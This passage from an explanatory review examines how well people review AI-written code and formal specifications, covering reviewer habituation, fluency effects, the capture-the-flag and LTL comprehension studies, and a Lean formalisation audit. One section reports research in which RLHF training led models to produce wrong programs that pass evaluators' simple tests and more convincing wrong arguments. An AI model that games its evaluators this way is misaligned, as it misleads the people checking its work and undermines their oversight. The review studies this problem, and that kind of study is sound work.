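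Some developers at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also found that output had grown in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, while people wrote fewer review comments per line of code. Accounts that run fleets of automated agents had far fewer comments per line still. Comments per line is a rough measure, though, because it falls when programs get longer, even if people spend as long on each change as before.

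### Do reviewers become more lenient over time?

The experiments with authorship labels were too short to show whether people relax as they get used to an agent, but project records can cover the same people for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Line-specific comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

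Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues also argue that reviewers with good reason to trust an agent more would approve more of its work but inspect it just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less.

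But comments mostly record the problems people find, not how hard they look. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also have found fewer problems and approved more changes. This is a serious possibility, because the agents received updates during 2025 and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog, but the wait includes the time before anyone opened the change, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading.

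Agarwal and colleagues found a seemingly opposite trend. Over half of merged agent-written requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% they found for human-written requests. Both results can be right because they cover mostly different months, and because more changes could be getting a review while each review becomes lighter.

### What the records leave out

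Merge rates are a poor measure of reviewers' vigilance. Suppose that two projects each receive 100 changes and merge 80. In the first, 80 changes are sound, and the reviewers reject all 20 faulty ones. In the second, only 65 are sound, and the reviewers merge those along with 15 of the 35 faulty ones. Comparing the two groups of reviewers requires knowing which changes were faulty.

Authorship is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues counted everything from a human account as human-written, even when the developer disclosed using AI. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human-written set because agents or other automated accounts had created them. If many AI-written changes remain among the "human" ones, AI-written and human-written changes will look more alike than they are. Reviewers may also treat changes from an agent's own account differently from AI-written code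 that a colleague submits under their own name.

Projects that accept agents may not be typical. Zhong and colleagues included only projects in which AI agents had reviewed at least 100 pull requests. Hora and Robbes found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had rules about AI contributions, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Of those rules, 78% allowed AI assistance and 74% required human involvement. Comparing changes within one project removes some of the differences between projects, but people may still give agents easier tasks than they take on themselves.

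### Too little time or too much trust?

Reviewers may let AI-written changes through because they have too many to read. A developer with five hours a week for review can spend 30 minutes on each of ten changes, but only six minutes on each of fifty. Six minutes may not be enough to work out what a change is for, so even a developer who doesn't trust AI at all may start approving whatever passes the tests.

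There is some evidence of this pressure. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 158 respondents found AI-authored changes harder to approve, and 27% of them mentioned the size or number of the changes or the strain of reviewing them. In a study of 294 projects, which *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also summarises, Afroz and colleagues found growing pressure from contributions. The merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than they estimated it would otherwise have been, so some projects seem to respond to the pressure by accepting a smaller share of contributions.

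A fault that reviewers miss may also spread. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical programming tasks in real projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was about 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. One careless approval could therefore leave the same busy reviewers with more faulty changes to check.

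A shortage of time would explain why people can demand strong evidence in a survey and still leave few comments at work. It is a weaker explanation for Yu and colleagues' finding that approvals rose for agents' changes but fell for people's, since a backlog should affect both. It also doesn't explain the developer who read every line of unfamiliar Go.

The two explanations can also work together. In the attention account from aviation research, busy people stop watching whatever seems to be under control. Reviewers with too much to read have to skim something, and if they skim AI-written changes because those usually turn out fine, they are short of time and over-trusting at once. Still, the explanations make different predictions about the faults that reviewers miss:

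| Situation | If reviewers only lack time | If they over-trust AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few changes are waiting | They miss equal shares in AI-written and human-written code | They miss more in AI-written code |
| The queue grows | They miss more in both | They miss more, mainly in AI-written code |
| One agent has a long run of sound changes, with the queue unchanged | No effect | They miss more of that agent's faults |
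| An agent makes a conspicuous mistake | No effect | They miss fewer of its faults for a while |

Researchers can't test these predictions with existing records, because the records don't show how many faults reviewers had a chance to find. A project could plant similar faults in AI-written and human-written changes, with the maintainers' consent and a safeguard to remove them before release. It would also need to record how many changes were waiting, how long the reviewer had each one open, and how many correct changes the reviewer rejected. It would take less work to trace later bug fixes back to the changes that caused them, but researchers would then also have to count the faults that reviewers caught before merging. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a careless reviewer from an author who makes many mistakes.

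## Do fluent code and explanations make errors harder to catch?

In experiments with ordinary prose, people accept more of an AI's answers, including wrong ones, when the AI explains them. There is less evidence on code, and it is less consistent. Programmers reuse more AI-written code when it has comments. But in an experiment that did count accepted errors, people accepted more wrong programs from a model whose code had become harder to read. None of these experiments used formal notation.

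### Ease of reading and judgments of truth

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease that comes with perceiving or thinking about something. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* explains that researchers distinguish perceptual from conceptual fluency. Text in a clear typeface is perceptually fluent because the words are easy to recognise, while a well-organised explanation is conceptually fluent because its meaning is easy to grasp.

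People are slightly more inclined to believe statements that are easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, which is chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true more often, regardless of whether they were actually true. The effect was small (d = 0.13). Repeating a statement increases belief in it more, with an average d of 0.49 in Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies.

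Simple writing can also make its author seem more competent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports three experiments in which readers thought writers less intelligent when their text was more complex. Most undergraduates admitted they had made their vocabulary more complex to seem clever.

If people are too quick to believe text that is easy to read, making it harder to read might help them catch errors. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* tested this by asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. A hard-to-read font helped people notice the mistake, but it also reduced correct answers to a question that contained no mistake. The font may therefore have made people warier of every question without making them better at telling sound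 questions from faulty ones.

The claim that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning has replicated poorly. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the original study found a large benefit for syllogisms, or short logical arguments (d = 0.64). Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found none (d = −0.03). *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled an early experiment on maths problems with 16 attempts to replicate it, and found that hard-to-read fonts made people slightly slower but no more accurate. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that some of this research counted only correct answers, so it could have missed a change in people's readiness to say yes.

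Printing AI-written code in a hard-to-read typeface is therefore unlikely to help reviewers much. The worry about AI output is that sensible names, tidy comments and confident explanations make errors harder to catch, and results for fonts may not carry over to these. In *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) found that the effect of fluency depends on whether what makes something easy to process matches what people are judging.

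### Explanations in prose

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations make people believe a language model more. Each of 301 people read a model's answers to 40 quiz questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For most participants, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how sure it sounded. With GPT-3.5, for example, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest version stated only the answer and how sure the model was of it.

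Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this by the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, both close to guessing, and the analysis gave moderate evidence that the true difference is zero.

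These participants had few ways to check an answer because most lacked specialist knowledge and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. A code reviewer can run the program or ask a colleague, so length may matter less in code review than it did in this study.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined people's decisions, not just their confidence. The study recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI suggested an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually highlighted words for the reviews and a one- or two-sentence argument for the logic questions. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so always following it was not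 the best strategy.

The arguments for the logic questions came from a test preparation book that explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants saw an argument as well written as those for correct answers.

In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the AI's chosen answer improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

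The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its explanations did about five percentage points better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes in this task were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. If so, explanations do the most harm when errors are already hard to spot.

Retrieved passages can have this effect too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with the help of a model's explanation, retrieved passages, or both. When people with any of this help judged wrongly, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who read retrieved passages were more confident than those who read only an explanation, including when they were wrong. Relevant text may raise confidence even when nobody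 wrote it to persuade.

### Comments and readable code

Comments, which are notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores, are the nearest thing in code to a written explanation. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked programmers to solve a short JavaScript problem alone, then showed them a ChatGPT solution with or without comments and let them revise their own. The researchers measured how similar the final program was to ChatGPT's, excluding comments.

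The 173 programmers in the analysis used more of the AI's code when it had comments (p = 0.027). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, assuming the usual scaling for such a score, and did not vary detectably with the programmers' experience. The evidence is modest, though. The reported p-value for the whole model is 0.46, which must be a misprint, because the other figures give about 0.046. The researchers also appear to have asked ChatGPT for the commented and uncommented versions separately, so the code may have differed in more than its comments.

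Every solution in this experiment was correct, so using more of the code was a good choice. The result shows that comments affect what programmers accept, but not that they make programmers accept mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a more concerning finding by Börstler and Paech. People thought they understood code better when it had comments, even poor ones.

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) studied where programmers look. Twenty-one students wrote a Minesweeper game in Python, spending 20 minutes working with GitHub Copilot and 20 minutes taking turns typing with a human partner. Al Madi had usable eye-tracking data for 15 of them.

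| | With Copilot | Typing, partner watching | Watching, partner typing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time looking at each word or symbol | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Average number of looks at each | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Readability of the code, out of 4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The differences in visual attention were statistically significant, and Al Madi suggests that they may reflect automation bias. Some students accepted Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection. Easier code is unlikely to explain the shorter looks. The five programmers who rated the code without knowing its source found Copilot's no more readable than the rest, and it scored as significantly harder on one standard measure of difficulty.

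There may also be more ordinary reasons why students spent less time looking at Copilot's code. They tended to produce more code per minute with Copilot, so they had less time for each part of it. People also watch their own code as they type it, which adds to the time they spend looking at it. Khojah and colleagues, by contrast, found that reviewers spent longer on code with an AI label. Neither experiment counted the errors people caught.

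AI-written code may not be easier to read than human-written code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found the two about equally readable overall, though with different readability problems.

Programmers' sense of having checked code well also seems to depend on things other than how they checked it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with AI. Just over half described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but had no reliable connection with the checks they described. The accounts are recollections, and some respondents probably left out checks they had made.

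### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training shifts the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. People can only reward what looks right to them, so this process can favour convincing mistakes.

In an invented example, a model writes 100 programs, half of them correct, and a rater approves 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The rater has caught 70% of the wrong programs. Training then makes the model write only programs like the 60 that the rater approved. Three quarters of its programs are now correct, up from half, but the same rater would approve every wrong one. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

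*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in small models of that time. Some models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, while another wrote Python programs. Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

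| Task | Training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Predicted ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on programs (p = 0.049). Less effort does not explain the result, since the evaluators spent 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests.

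The arguments about the passages fit the idea that fluency hides mistakes. Before training, a wrong argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which made it easy to reject. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable.

The trained model's wrong programs, by contrast, were hard to follow because they had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead. The evaluators' tests were usually simple, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed the evaluator's first test.

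The reward for programs explains this difference. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote roughly two simple tests per program, so they trained the model without human ratings of its programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available. Training therefore favoured programs that pass simple tests, whether or not they were readable. In general, the mistakes that survive depend on how people check. If raters mostly read the explanation, training should produce wrong answers with good explanations.

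The result may be weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut most passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the model that assigned rewards never received the passage. Under these conditions, the language model had no way to be right more often and could only become more persuasive.

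They then repeated one of the two question-answering setups with full passages, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw any sign of rewards rising while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern did not return, so the shortened passages alone may not have caused that pattern.

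The finding on programs has held up better, though not completely. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the model's solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says that its authors would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included there, the original researchers argue that such cuts are common in training and that real raters seldom have time to read a long source either.

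Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and nobody else seems to have by late 2026. The evaluators in the original experiment did approve more wrong programs, whatever the cause. It is much less certain that training current models has the same effect, since developers now have larger models and can reward programs for passing far more than two tests.

### When clear writing helps reviewers

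Clear code and explanations also make real faults easier to find. In one example from Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model before training put part of a wrong program into a separate function called "check", where evaluators could easily locate the error. The trained model's version had no separate functions, and its errors were harder to see. Singh and colleagues similarly found that reviewers accept more wrong suggestions when the code is complex. Comments can help as well. Li and colleagues cite a study by Kolodziej in which people understood commented code faster and answered more questions about it correctly.

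Similar evidence exists outside programming. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* describes an experiment in which people who saw a health infographic identified false health news better, and trusted it less, than people who read an ordinary news story. A clear presentation may have left them more attention for judging the content.

Explanations can help people judge an answer if their wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues computed the probability a model assigned to its own answer, which users do not normally see. They then selected the explanations whose wording matched this probability, so that "I am not sure" came with low-probability answers. These explanations were no harder to read than the default ones, but people who read them had confidence closer to the model's true accuracy and were better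 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Deliberately making AI output obscure would therefore be a mistake. Fluency harms review when people wrongly treat it as a sign of correctness.

### Does neat work still indicate careful work?

Neatness in human-written code is probably some evidence that the code is correct. A programmer who leaves inconsistent names and an outdated comment may also have forgotten to handle an empty input, because both kinds of mistake come from haste. A language model can write neatly without taking extra care, so its incorrect code may look as neat as its correct code.

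The consequences are easy to calculate for invented figures. Suppose that 20% of changes are faulty, whoever wrote them. People write neatly in 80% of their sound changes and 40% of their faulty ones, while an AI writes neatly in 95% of both. The chance that a neat human-written change is faulty is then

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The risk is still 20% for a neat AI-written change. A reviewer who finds neatness equally reassuring in both cases would underestimate the risk in the AI's work by almost half.

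The reviewer also loses a way to choose which changes to check more closely. With these figures, 43% of the untidy human-written changes are faulty, so a busy reviewer can sensibly spend more time on them. Among AI-written changes, untidiness is rare and unrelated to faults.

No study seems to have measured these proportions for real code. A fairly simple study could have people rate the neatness of many human-written and AI-written programs, test each program thoroughly, and compare how well neatness predicts failure for each kind of author. Al Madi measured style but did not relate it to correctness. Code that students wrote with Copilot had 0.21 style errors per line, compared with 0.54 and 0.26 in the two conditions with a human partner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

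The best evidence that an explanation's persuasiveness is only weakly linked to the answer's correctness comes from prose rather than code. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a model's default explanations rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time. The model's internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations gave readers little of the information those probabilities contained. Experts might have noticed more, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier.

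Applying any of this to formal specifications is inference. The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment are about as close as the research comes, but people answered those in English. Reviewers may be especially tempted to rely on a tidy comment in a specification, because many people find the formula hard to read.

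## How well do people check formal specifications, whoever wrote them?

People miss many errors in formal specifications even when AI plays no part. In the experiment closest to specification review, people gave the right verdict less than half the time and tended to approve faulty specifications. Experts with plenty of time probably do much better, but they still miss some errors. In one careful project, mathematicians wrote and reviewed formal versions of theorems from 50 papers, and later audits found mistakes in 11 of them.

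### Capture the flag

Robotics researchers often describe formal specifications as easy to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time. None included an experiment in which anyone but the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

Siu and colleagues therefore ran one, with 62 adults. Thirteen described themselves as familiar with formal methods, and the other 49 had less experience or none. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red team, which never moves. Participants chose between three answers:

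- the specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins the game;
- it is invalid, because no plan can meet it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that meets it lets blue lose.

Participants first practised with feedback. They earned a fixed $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and top scorers could earn $25 more, so they had some reason to try.

Here is an invented example of such a judgment. Blue starts at home at time 0, the flag is six steps away, and the game ends at time 20. The specification has three conditions, and a plan must meet them all:

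- F₀₋₁₀ (blue is at the flag)
- F₀₋₂₀ (blue is at home)
- G₀₋₂₀ (blue is not on red's square)

F means "at some moment in this period" and G means "at every moment in this period". Most readers will read this as a sequence of events in which blue fetches the flag, comes home and keeps away from red. A plan that follows this sequence meets all three conditions and wins, so "valid" is a tempting answer.

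But the second condition doesn't say that blue must be at home *after* reaching the flag. Blue is at home at time 0, so every plan meets this condition before anyone moves. Blue could walk to the flag, stay there until the game ends, and still meet the specification. The right answer is therefore the third one. Putting the second condition inside the first would repair the specification:

F₀₋₁₀ (blue is at the flag and F₀₋₁₀ (blue is at home))

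The inner period now starts when blue is at the flag. To notice the fault, a reader has to look for a plan that obeys the specification but fails, because finding one that wins shows only that winning is possible.

### Less than half right

Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants' average is poor even allowing for the strict scoring, which gave no credit to a participant who saw that a specification was faulty but picked the wrong kind of invalidity.

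Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly (d = 0.82) but usually misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this tendency to answer "valid" an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This shortcut leads people to accept every valid specification, but also every faulty one that permits a win.

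In signal detection terms, these participants look like lenient reviewers with a high criterion c. But if the shortcut explains their answers, telling them to be stricter would not help much, because they would reject more specifications of both kinds and still not know how to find the losing plan.

Participants were barely more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones (d = 0.09). Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28), but the 13 participants who had it were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. A project that rechecked only the approvals its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore miss many of the bad ones.

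Siu and colleagues also tried three ways of presenting the specifications: the raw formula, an indented English version, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This may be because translation removes the unfamiliar symbols but still leaves readers with the same reasoning to do. In the invented example, the second condition becomes "at some time from 0 to 20, blue is at home" in English, which has the same gap as the formula.

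Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, although the results trended slightly in that direction. All of the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols), so this is weak evidence about the much longer ones that real systems need.

The 45% figure should not be applied to professional reviewers, because most participants had no background in formal methods and the kind of task was new to all of them. More practice might help, and a 2024 follow-up tried active training. Still, participants did this badly even though they had just learned the rules, knew that some specifications were faulty, and were paid for identifying them.

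### Everyday habits of inference

Trained people also make systematic errors. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments from the 1990s on Z, a notation for specifying software. The 120 participants were academic staff, students and professionals who already knew Z and had an average of 4.6 years' experience.

One experiment tested how 40 of them reasoned with "if … then". A typical task contained this line from the specification of a nuclear reactor's control program (⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not"):

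coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)

Suppose a specification says that if the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the program must not report that the reactor is OK. If the program doesn't report that the reactor is OK, we can't infer anything about the temperature, because the reactor could have some other problem. But in everyday conversation people often take "if" to mean "if and only if", and someone with that habit will conclude that the cooler is too hot.

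Participants got 98% of tasks right when they could infer directly from a high temperature that "OK" would not be reported. They got 83% right when they had to reason backwards, from a report of "OK" to a temperature that is not too high. The other two patterns are fallacies, in which no conclusion follows, and participants avoided them 73% and 85% of the time.

These two figures are probably swapped in the paper by Vinter and colleagues, who give the higher one for the pattern in the reactor example. In their discussion they describe that pattern as the hardest of all, and their statistical model supports this. In the worst version of the reactor pattern, up to 45% of people drew the false conclusion.

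Half the participants saw tasks about realistic systems such as the reactor, and half saw the same logic applied to colours and shapes. The realistic group scored 90% and the abstract group 79%, but in the other three experiments the abstract group did better on many tasks. Vinter and colleagues found signs that realism sometimes helped people reason and sometimes led them to judge a conclusion by whether they already believed it.

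This second effect is a particular danger in review. A reviewer who knows what a sorting program should do may wrongly assume that the formula requires it.

The wording of a specification can also make the same inference easier or harder. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model that predicts how likely a person is to reason correctly, given their expertise, the type of inference and whether the content is realistic. They applied it to a missile system that reports either a hit or a miss, with the rule "if the missile is not at the target, report a miss". When the program reports a hit, the reader has to conclude that the missile is at the target. The model predicts that an expert would fail to do this 4.4% of the time. If the rule is reworded as the equivalent "if the program reports a hit, the missile is at the target", the predicted failure rate falls to 0.5%. These predictions are rough,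 because the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in people's answers.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English, and Vinter and colleagues warn that teams may overlook shared errors like this in peer review. If two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%, but if they miss faults because of the same habit of inference, the pair could miss almost 30%.

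### Misreading "until" and forgetting "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of the language in the capture-the-flag experiment, after two of them went to a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew LTL.

The study tested 57 students taking a logic course, then 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, then 11 more students who explained their thinking aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula.

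Much of the difficulty came from small words such as "until" and "always". The formula "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the 57 students gave a translation that allowed the red light to stay on forever. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without "always" in front, "if red is on, blue is on" constrains only the first moment.

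Such omissions are easy to make because English leaves so much of this unsaid, and they are easy to miss in review because the reviewer tends to supply the same unsaid word. Even the researchers got 28% of their formulas wrong. They had no tools for checking the meaning of a formula and were answering a survey as a favour, so their finished work is presumably better. But it would be a mistake to assume human-written specifications are nearly faultless when comparing AI with them.

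### Why the scores differ so much

Other students have done considerably better than Siu's participants. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students taking a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about common symbols, 79% of questions about "if … then", and 66% of questions about an "if … then" inside another one.

The main reason for the differences is probably that the experiments set different tasks. Vinter and colleagues had already made a similar point in their first experiment. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, treated reading, writing, understanding, translating and reasoning as five separate activities. The results below are in order of difficulty:

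| Task | Participants | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check one sequence of events against an LTL formula | Greenman's 29 researchers | about 97% |
| The same | Greenman's 57 students | about 88% |
| Answer questions about common symbols in Z | Bollin's students | 89% |
| Put an LTL formula into English | Greenman's researchers | 85% |
| The same | Greenman's 57 students | 77% |
| Write an LTL formula from English | Greenman's researchers | 72% |
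| The same | Greenman's 57 students | 53% |
| Judge everything that a specification permits | Siu's participants | 45% |

(The first two figures count only the errors that Greenman and colleagues could trace to a misconception, so the true scores may be a little lower.)

In the easiest tasks, the experimenter supplies a specific case to check. Greenman's participants received one sequence of events and checked it against the formula step by step. Bollin's students received a small specification with some input and chose the result. Siu's participants, by contrast, had to consider every plan the specification allowed, without being shown the one that would fail.

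Translation is somewhere in between. A person can translate a formula accurately, word for word, without noticing what it permits. Someone may correctly translate the second condition in the capture-the-flag example as "blue is at home at some point" and still approve the specification.

Bollin's students also had more trouble when something important was missing, getting only 63% right when an operation was incomplete. In one example, the conditions for adding an item did not cover every situation, and the students had to work out what happened in the others. The order-only sorting specification has a similar fault because it leaves out a requirement.

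The studies differed in their participants' training as well as in their tasks. All of Greenman's and Bollin's participants had studied the notation, while most of Siu's had not. A guess is also more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than on one with three answers. Training probably explains part of the gap, but there is some evidence that trained people also lean towards "valid". When Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data, people were right significantly more often than wrong in every condition except one, a set of sequences that did *not* satisfy the formula.

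### Engineers at Bosch

Professional engineers report similar difficulties. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch who had some experience of formal methods. Of these, 73% found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications, and this was the most common answer at every level from novice to expert. One safety engineer, an expert in formal methods, said of temporal formulas, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

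Thirteen of the engineers also took a test. They received the output of a model checker, software that tests a model of a system against its specification and lists the steps leading to any violation it finds. The system was a simplified airbag, and the specifications of its parts did not guarantee what the specification of the whole required. The researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the output.

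Four of the 13 engineers fully identified the inconsistent specifications, one partly identified them, four answered incorrectly and four gave no answer. Yet nine agreed, at least somewhat, that the output let them understand the inconsistencies. As in the capture-the-flag experiment, people's belief that they understood did not reliably indicate whether they did.

The engineers did a second test with a more complicated steering system. This time the software explained the fault in near-English and named the components involved. Nine engineers identified all the inconsistent specifications and the other four identified some. The explanation may well have helped, but Kaleeswaran and colleagues had no control group, and the engineers had already practised on the airbag.

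This test was in one way easier than reviewing a specification, because the engineers knew there was a fault and had an example of it, whereas a reviewer has to find out whether there is one. The test also concerned specifications that conflict with each other, but a specification can be consistent and still not match what its author intended.

### Theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

The participants in these experiments had little time and little at stake, but mathematicians with ample time and a lot at stake also left errors. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) describe writing formal versions of the main results of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics. They wrote the statements by hand in Lean over ten months and did not write proofs.

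They had chosen relatively easy statements. They picked mostly papers whose theorems Lean's mathematics library could already express, from the 207 that the journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. For 36 of the 50, the library already contained every definition they needed, and other mathematicians had reviewed those definitions.

The team then reviewed each statement in depth, looking for edge cases that came out wrong, missing conditions, and inconsistencies with the paper or misreadings of it. The reviewers knew both Lean and a range of mathematical fields, and when a paper's meaning was unclear, they asked its authors.

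After this review, the team ran three AI audits on each file, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The team told the models to look for subtle errors and suggested trying to prove or disprove special cases. People then checked the models' findings.

| Result of the audits | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
| A missing condition in the published theorem itself | 7 |
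| A mistake in the formal statement | 11 |

So at least 22% of the papers still had a mistake in their formal version after an expert review. The true figure could be higher because the audits may have missed some mistakes. Browning and colleagues do not describe the mistakes, which they fixed before releasing the statements, so it is hard to tell how serious they were.

The result also doesn't show what share of the mistakes the reviewers caught. Missing 11 would be a fairly good performance if they had found and fixed 40 before the audits, but a poor one if they had found only two. To calculate that share, the team would have needed to record what the review caught or plant errors in advance.

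The slips that Browning and colleagues list in the published theorems are almost all trivial. One theorem about random structures gives a bound that includes the logarithm of a certain size. If that size is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem needs to require a size of at least 2. Another theorem also lacks a condition, that a set is non-empty. The human reviewers had noticed slips in two other papers but missed the ones in these seven.

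Expert readers probably fill in such conditions without noticing, just as Greenman's participants filled in a missing "always". This habit helps them read mathematics, but it makes formal statements harder to check because Lean interprets every statement exactly as written.

By early October 2026, nobody had found another mistake in the statements, and people had used AI systems to prove 40 of the 50. Those proofs offer some reassurance, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean if the checker works properly. But a statement that is too weak is still true, and often easier to prove than the one its author intended.

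### The record of Formal Conjectures

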